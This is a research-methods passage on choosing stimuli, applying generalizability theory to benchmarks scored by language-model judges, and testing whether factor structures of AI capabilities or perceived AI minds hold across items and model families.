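Researchers often can't define the population of stimuli, let alone sample from it at random. Wells and Windschitl concede this and add that a critic could reject almost any experiment by asking for more stimuli. They don't think a small or nonrandom set makes a study unpublishable, but where stimuli plausibly differ in relevant ways, they ask for evidence or a reasoned argument that the chosen ones are near the middle of their category.

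Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, disagrees more fundamentally. In work with Andres Montealegre and Ioannis Evangelidis, Simonsohn argues that researchers should choose stimuli mainly to make sure that an effect has the hypothesized cause, and less to represent a population. Five to ten well-chosen stimuli can then be more than enough. Their Mix-and-Match procedure, presented in *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, draws stimuli systematically from different strata so that another team can repeat the selection.

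They also want researchers to plot the result for every stimulus. One study used 20 pairs of stories to test whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret wrongdoing if it was intentional. On average they did, but nearly half of the pairs showed no effect. The largest effect came from a pair in which a man cut himself either deliberately or by accident while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suspects that respondents wanted to get help for the man who did it deliberately, which has little to do with punishing wrongdoing.

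This advice suits an experiment that tests whether one thing causes another, but five to ten stimuli are too few for most dimensional studies. With ten entities, the correlation between two unrelated items has a standard error of about 0.33. Ten items are enough for at most three factors under Goldberg and Velicer's minimum of three items per factor. Researchers also usually use dimensional studies to draw conclusions about a population, such as "the dimensions of mind perception", so they can't ignore whether their stimuli are representative. The stratified selection is still useful, and so are the plots, which can show how each item's loading changes from one analysis to the next.

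### Generalizability theory

A score can depend on several things at once, including the questions, their format and the judge who grades the answers. Researchers can use generalizability theory to estimate how much variance comes from each source, then predict how reliable the scores would be with more questions, formats or judges.

Suppose that a researcher scores language models on questions in one or more formats, such as multiple choice or free response. The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in average scores that reflects lasting differences between models:

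$$G=\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{mf}^2}{n_f}+\dfrac{\sigma_{mi}^2}{n_i}}$$

The variance between models is $\sigma_m^2$. The terms $\sigma_{mf}^2$ and $\sigma_{mi}^2$ reflect how much a model's relative standing changes with the format and with the item, respectively. There are $n_f$ formats and $n_i$ items. In an invented example, the three variances are 1, 1 and 8.

| Items | Formats | Generalizability |
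|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.75 |

Questions are by far the largest source of variance, but averaging over 100 of them removes nearly all of that variance. Adding questions in a single format doesn't reduce the variance due to format, so 12 questions spread over four formats do better than any number of questions in one.

Repeating the same questions helps even less. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates this with artificial data in which three language models grade 120 short texts using four wordings of the instructions. Repeated grades from the same model and wording agree closely, with a typical reliability of .93. But the generalizability of a single grade to other models and wordings is only .74, and averaging five repeated grades raises it only to .78. Averaging one grade from each combination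 of two models and two wordings raises it to .88, with four calls instead of five.

### When the judge is a language model

Many benchmarks use a language model to grade open-ended answers. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied generalizability theory to 350,000 such grades. In the main part of the study, nine AI judges scored answers from 42 systems on a scale from 0 to 5. If $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between systems and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ reflects how much judges disagree about which systems are better, then adding items under a single judge can raise generalizability only to

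$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{sj}^2}$$

For MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, this ceiling was 0.60 with nine judges, including a deliberately weak model and an outdated one. With only the six current judges, the ceiling rose to 0.80, and three other sets of questions had ceilings between 0.83 and 0.93. Any generalizability figure for a benchmark therefore depends on which judges the researcher considers acceptable. The 42 systems were 14 models with three prompts each, so Anand's estimates of the variance between systems rest on only 14 distinct models.

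Asking judges a different question can raise this ceiling, although adding items can't. When judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, they hardly disagreed about the systems, and the ceiling was 0.99 for 11 systems. This format has its own bias, since a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Averaging over both orders corrects for the average bias.

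The choice of models matters too. When Anand kept only ten leading models, the share of variance due to differences between models fell to 1.9–4.2% on three of the four question sets. Because of this range restriction, a benchmark that reliably ranks a wide mix of models can be unreliable for ranking the best ones.

A pilot study can show which source of variance is largest. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared a safety benchmark with MMLU, whose multiple-choice questions need no judge. On the safety benchmark, judges and their interactions with items and prompts accounted for 73% of the error variance in the average score. This share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing removed any one of the three judges. On MMLU, about 80% of the error variance came from differences between questions and less than 3% from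 the wording of the prompt. A researcher who can afford more data would therefore reduce error most by adding judges to the safety benchmark and questions to MMLU.

### From scores to factors

A high generalizability coefficient doesn't show how many factors there are. In the earlier example, arithmetic ability and verbal ability correlate 0.4, and every test loads 0.8 on its own ability. The total score on 20 arithmetic and 20 verbal tests has a reliability of about 0.97 (Cronbach's alpha), even though the tests measure two distinct abilities.

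Differences between judges can lower reliability without changing the factors. If one judge grades every answer a point lower than another, the average scores depend on the choice of judge, but the correlations between tasks stay the same because subtracting a constant from every model's score doesn't affect them. To find out whether factors hold for new stimuli, the researcher has to change the stimuli and repeat the factor analysis.

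### Changing the items

The simplest check is to split the items randomly into two halves, extract the same number of factors from each, and correlate the entities' scores on matching factors, as Saucier did with adjectives. This reveals factors that depend on a handful of items. If a factor has only three markers, one half will contain at most one of them, so the factor will usually fail the check. It may still be real, since a real ability measured by only three tests would also fail.

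Purely random splits also disadvantage somewhat larger factors, because they often divide a factor's items unevenly. If six of 40 items measure an ability, only about a third of splits give each half three of them. It's better to sort the items by topic, split each topic in half, and repeat the whole procedure many times.

If a list has no items about some topic, such as hunger or pain, neither half will cover it. If several items are rewordings of one statement, some will probably land in each half, so researchers should put all rewordings of a statement in the same half. And because both halves use the same entities, a factor that comes from one unusual model will appear in both.

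Researchers can also set some tasks aside, estimate the factors from the rest, and use those factors to predict scores on the held-out tasks. They use some models' scores on a held-out task to estimate its loadings, then predict the other models' scores. This guards against keeping too many factors, because extra factors always improve the fit to the original tasks but often make predictions for new tasks worse. The predictions should also be more accurate than those from simple alternatives, such as each model's average score or its size.

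The result depends on which stimuli the researcher sets aside. In the example above, the total score on five arithmetic tests correlates 0.76 with a sixth arithmetic test but only 0.30 with a verbal test. Setting aside one arithmetic test can therefore support a claim about arithmetic, but to support a claim about ability in general, the researcher has to set aside all tests of one kind. Prediction accuracy can't be used to choose a rotation, because every rotation predicts equally well.

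### Changing the entities

A researcher can test whether factors depend on one company's models by repeating the analysis with one model family left out at a time. Contreras used this method to find that the Verbosity factor depended on OpenAI's models. Leaving out individual models is a much weaker test, because other models from the same family stay in the data.

Leaving out one of 17 equally sized families keeps 94% of the models, so close agreement with the full analysis is unsurprising. A harder test is to divide the families into two groups and estimate the factors separately in each. Researchers can also use a bootstrap, in which they draw a new sample of families at random with replacement, rerun the analysis on it, and do this perhaps 1,000 times. With 20 families, a typical sample includes about 13 different ones.

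Researchers cannot use methods of this kind to determine whether two skills correlate only because every company works on both at once. To show that the skills can vary independently, they would need models trained differently.

When both analyses use the same items, the researcher can compare the loadings with Tucker's congruence coefficient. The usual cut-offs are too lenient for a general factor, because the coefficient tends to be high when all loadings are positive. It is more useful to compare the coefficient with the values obtained by repeatedly shuffling one list of loadings so that the items no longer match.

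Congruence doesn't depend on the overall size of the loadings, so it stays at 1 if every loading falls by half. It also doesn't show whether the correlations between factors have changed.

Measurement invariance tests are more informative. If equal loadings fit both older and newer language models, any change in the correlations between factors comes from how capabilities are distributed among the models. If they don't, some items relate differently to the factors in the two groups. For example, a mathematics question may test reasoning in older models but memory in newer ones that saw it during training.

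Invariance tests work only if the factor model fits both groups, and they need many entities. With 20 AI models in each group, a test will detect only large differences, so passing is weak evidence of invariance. Because both groups answer the same items, the tests also can't detect a factor that those items don't measure.

### Changing items and entities together

A test that changes only the items may give a different result with other entities. In a crossed design, the researcher applies each set of items to each set of entities. The next table shows this design for the arithmetic and verbal tests, first with adults alone and then with equal numbers of adults and children. The adults score four standard deviations higher than the children on both abilities, and the abilities correlate 0.4 within each age group.

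| Tests | Adults only | Adults and children |
|---|---|---|
| 3 arithmetic, 3 verbal | 1.51 (two factors) | 0.42 (one factor) |
| 5 arithmetic, 1 verbal | 0.88 (one factor) | 0.28 (one factor) |

The numbers are second eigenvalues, and the researcher keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1. Only the balanced tests given to adults yield two factors. A researcher who started with that combination and changed both the tests and the sample would see the second factor disappear without knowing why. The other two cells show that either change alone removes it. Studies of faces and of perceived minds have mostly changed both at once, so their disagreements are hard to explain.

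A crossed design takes little extra effort with language models, since a model can answer thousands of questions with no loss of quality from fatigue. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* cites simulations suggesting that detecting small effects may require more than 100 stimuli, which could exhaust human participants and spoil their answers. With planned missingness, each person rates only a random subset of the stimuli.

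Suppose 1,000 people each rate a random 10 of 40 AI systems on a random 20 of 40 capacities. Each person then gives 200 ratings instead of 1,600. About 250 people rate each system, and about 240 rate any given pair of capacities. Only about 60 people rate a given pair of capacities for a given system, so the design is much better for studying the systems together than for a separate factor analysis of each.

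Judd and colleagues suggest a simpler alternative. If 30 people can each judge 15 targets, the researcher can divide the people into three groups of ten and give each group a different set of 15. The number of judgments stays the same, but the study covers 45 targets instead of 15.

### When a narrow selection is right

A researcher doesn't always want to generalize to new stimuli. For example, a hospital might plan to use a language model for 12 standard kinds of letter and want to know how the available models differ on them. Those 12 kinds are the whole population of interest, so adding poetry or chess would only obscure those differences.

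Generalizability theory handles this by treating the condition as fixed. In the invented example with 100 questions in one format, generalizability was 0.48 because differences specific to that format counted as error. If the claim concerns only that format, those differences count as part of what the researcher wants to measure, and the same data give a coefficient of 2/2.08, or 0.96. Kishore makes the same point about AI graders and asks researchers to state which claim they are making.

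Deliberate selection is also reasonable when the researcher isn't comparing stimuli. Wells and Windschitl give the example of a memory experiment in which everyone sees the same face but thinks about it in different ways. Likewise, a study of how advertising affects people's view of chatbots could show each group the same chatbot but a different advertisement. The chatbot's peculiarities then can't explain a difference between the groups, though the effect might be larger or smaller for another chatbot.

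Other ways of selecting items help with one purpose but hurt another. Anand recommends screening benchmark items for how well they distinguish between systems. Systems accounted for 16.6% of the variance in the items chosen this way, compared with 4% to 5% in MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2. Screening is a sensible way to rank systems with few questions, but it removes items on which systems perform alike, so a factor analysis of the rest would exaggerate how much the systems differ.

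None of this justifies a broad conclusion from a narrow list. Fixing the items doesn't make the entities representative either, so the hospital's results could still change when a new family of models comes out.

### A procedure for one study

Suppose a researcher wants to know which dimensions Americans use when they judge the minds of AI products. The following steps would show how much the answer depends on the stimuli.

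1. **Name the populations.** The researcher writes down which entities and items the conclusion should cover, for example AI products with at least a million American users and any mental capacity that people commonly attribute to humans, animals or machines. This definition excludes industrial robots and fictional AI, so the conclusion should too.

2. **List the candidates before choosing.** Capacities can come from earlier studies and from users' own descriptions of AI products. The researcher sorts them into, say, ten topics and draws eight at random from each, then draws products from every major type and limits the number from any one company. Publishing the full lists lets others repeat the draw.

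3. **Run a pilot.** A small crossed study shows how much ratings vary with people, products, wording and response format. If wording matters more than expected, the researcher should add wordings before adding people.

4. **Fix the analysis and set stimuli aside.** Before the main analysis, the researcher decides whether to analyze averages or individual answers, how to choose the number of factors, and which rotation to use. Two capacities from each topic and all products from a few companies stay out of the first analysis.

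5. **Change one thing at a time, then both.** The remaining six capacities per topic allow halves with three each. The researcher also repeats the analysis without each topic, each company and each type of product. Finally, the researcher tests the factors on the capacities and products that were set aside, first separately and then together.

6. **Report every change.** A table should give, for each analysis, the number of factors, their congruence with the originals where the items are the same, the congruence of shuffled loadings, and the capacities that moved to another factor. If the third factor disappears without companion chatbots, the researcher should say that people distinguish three dimensions in a set of products that includes companion chatbots, and two in the rest.
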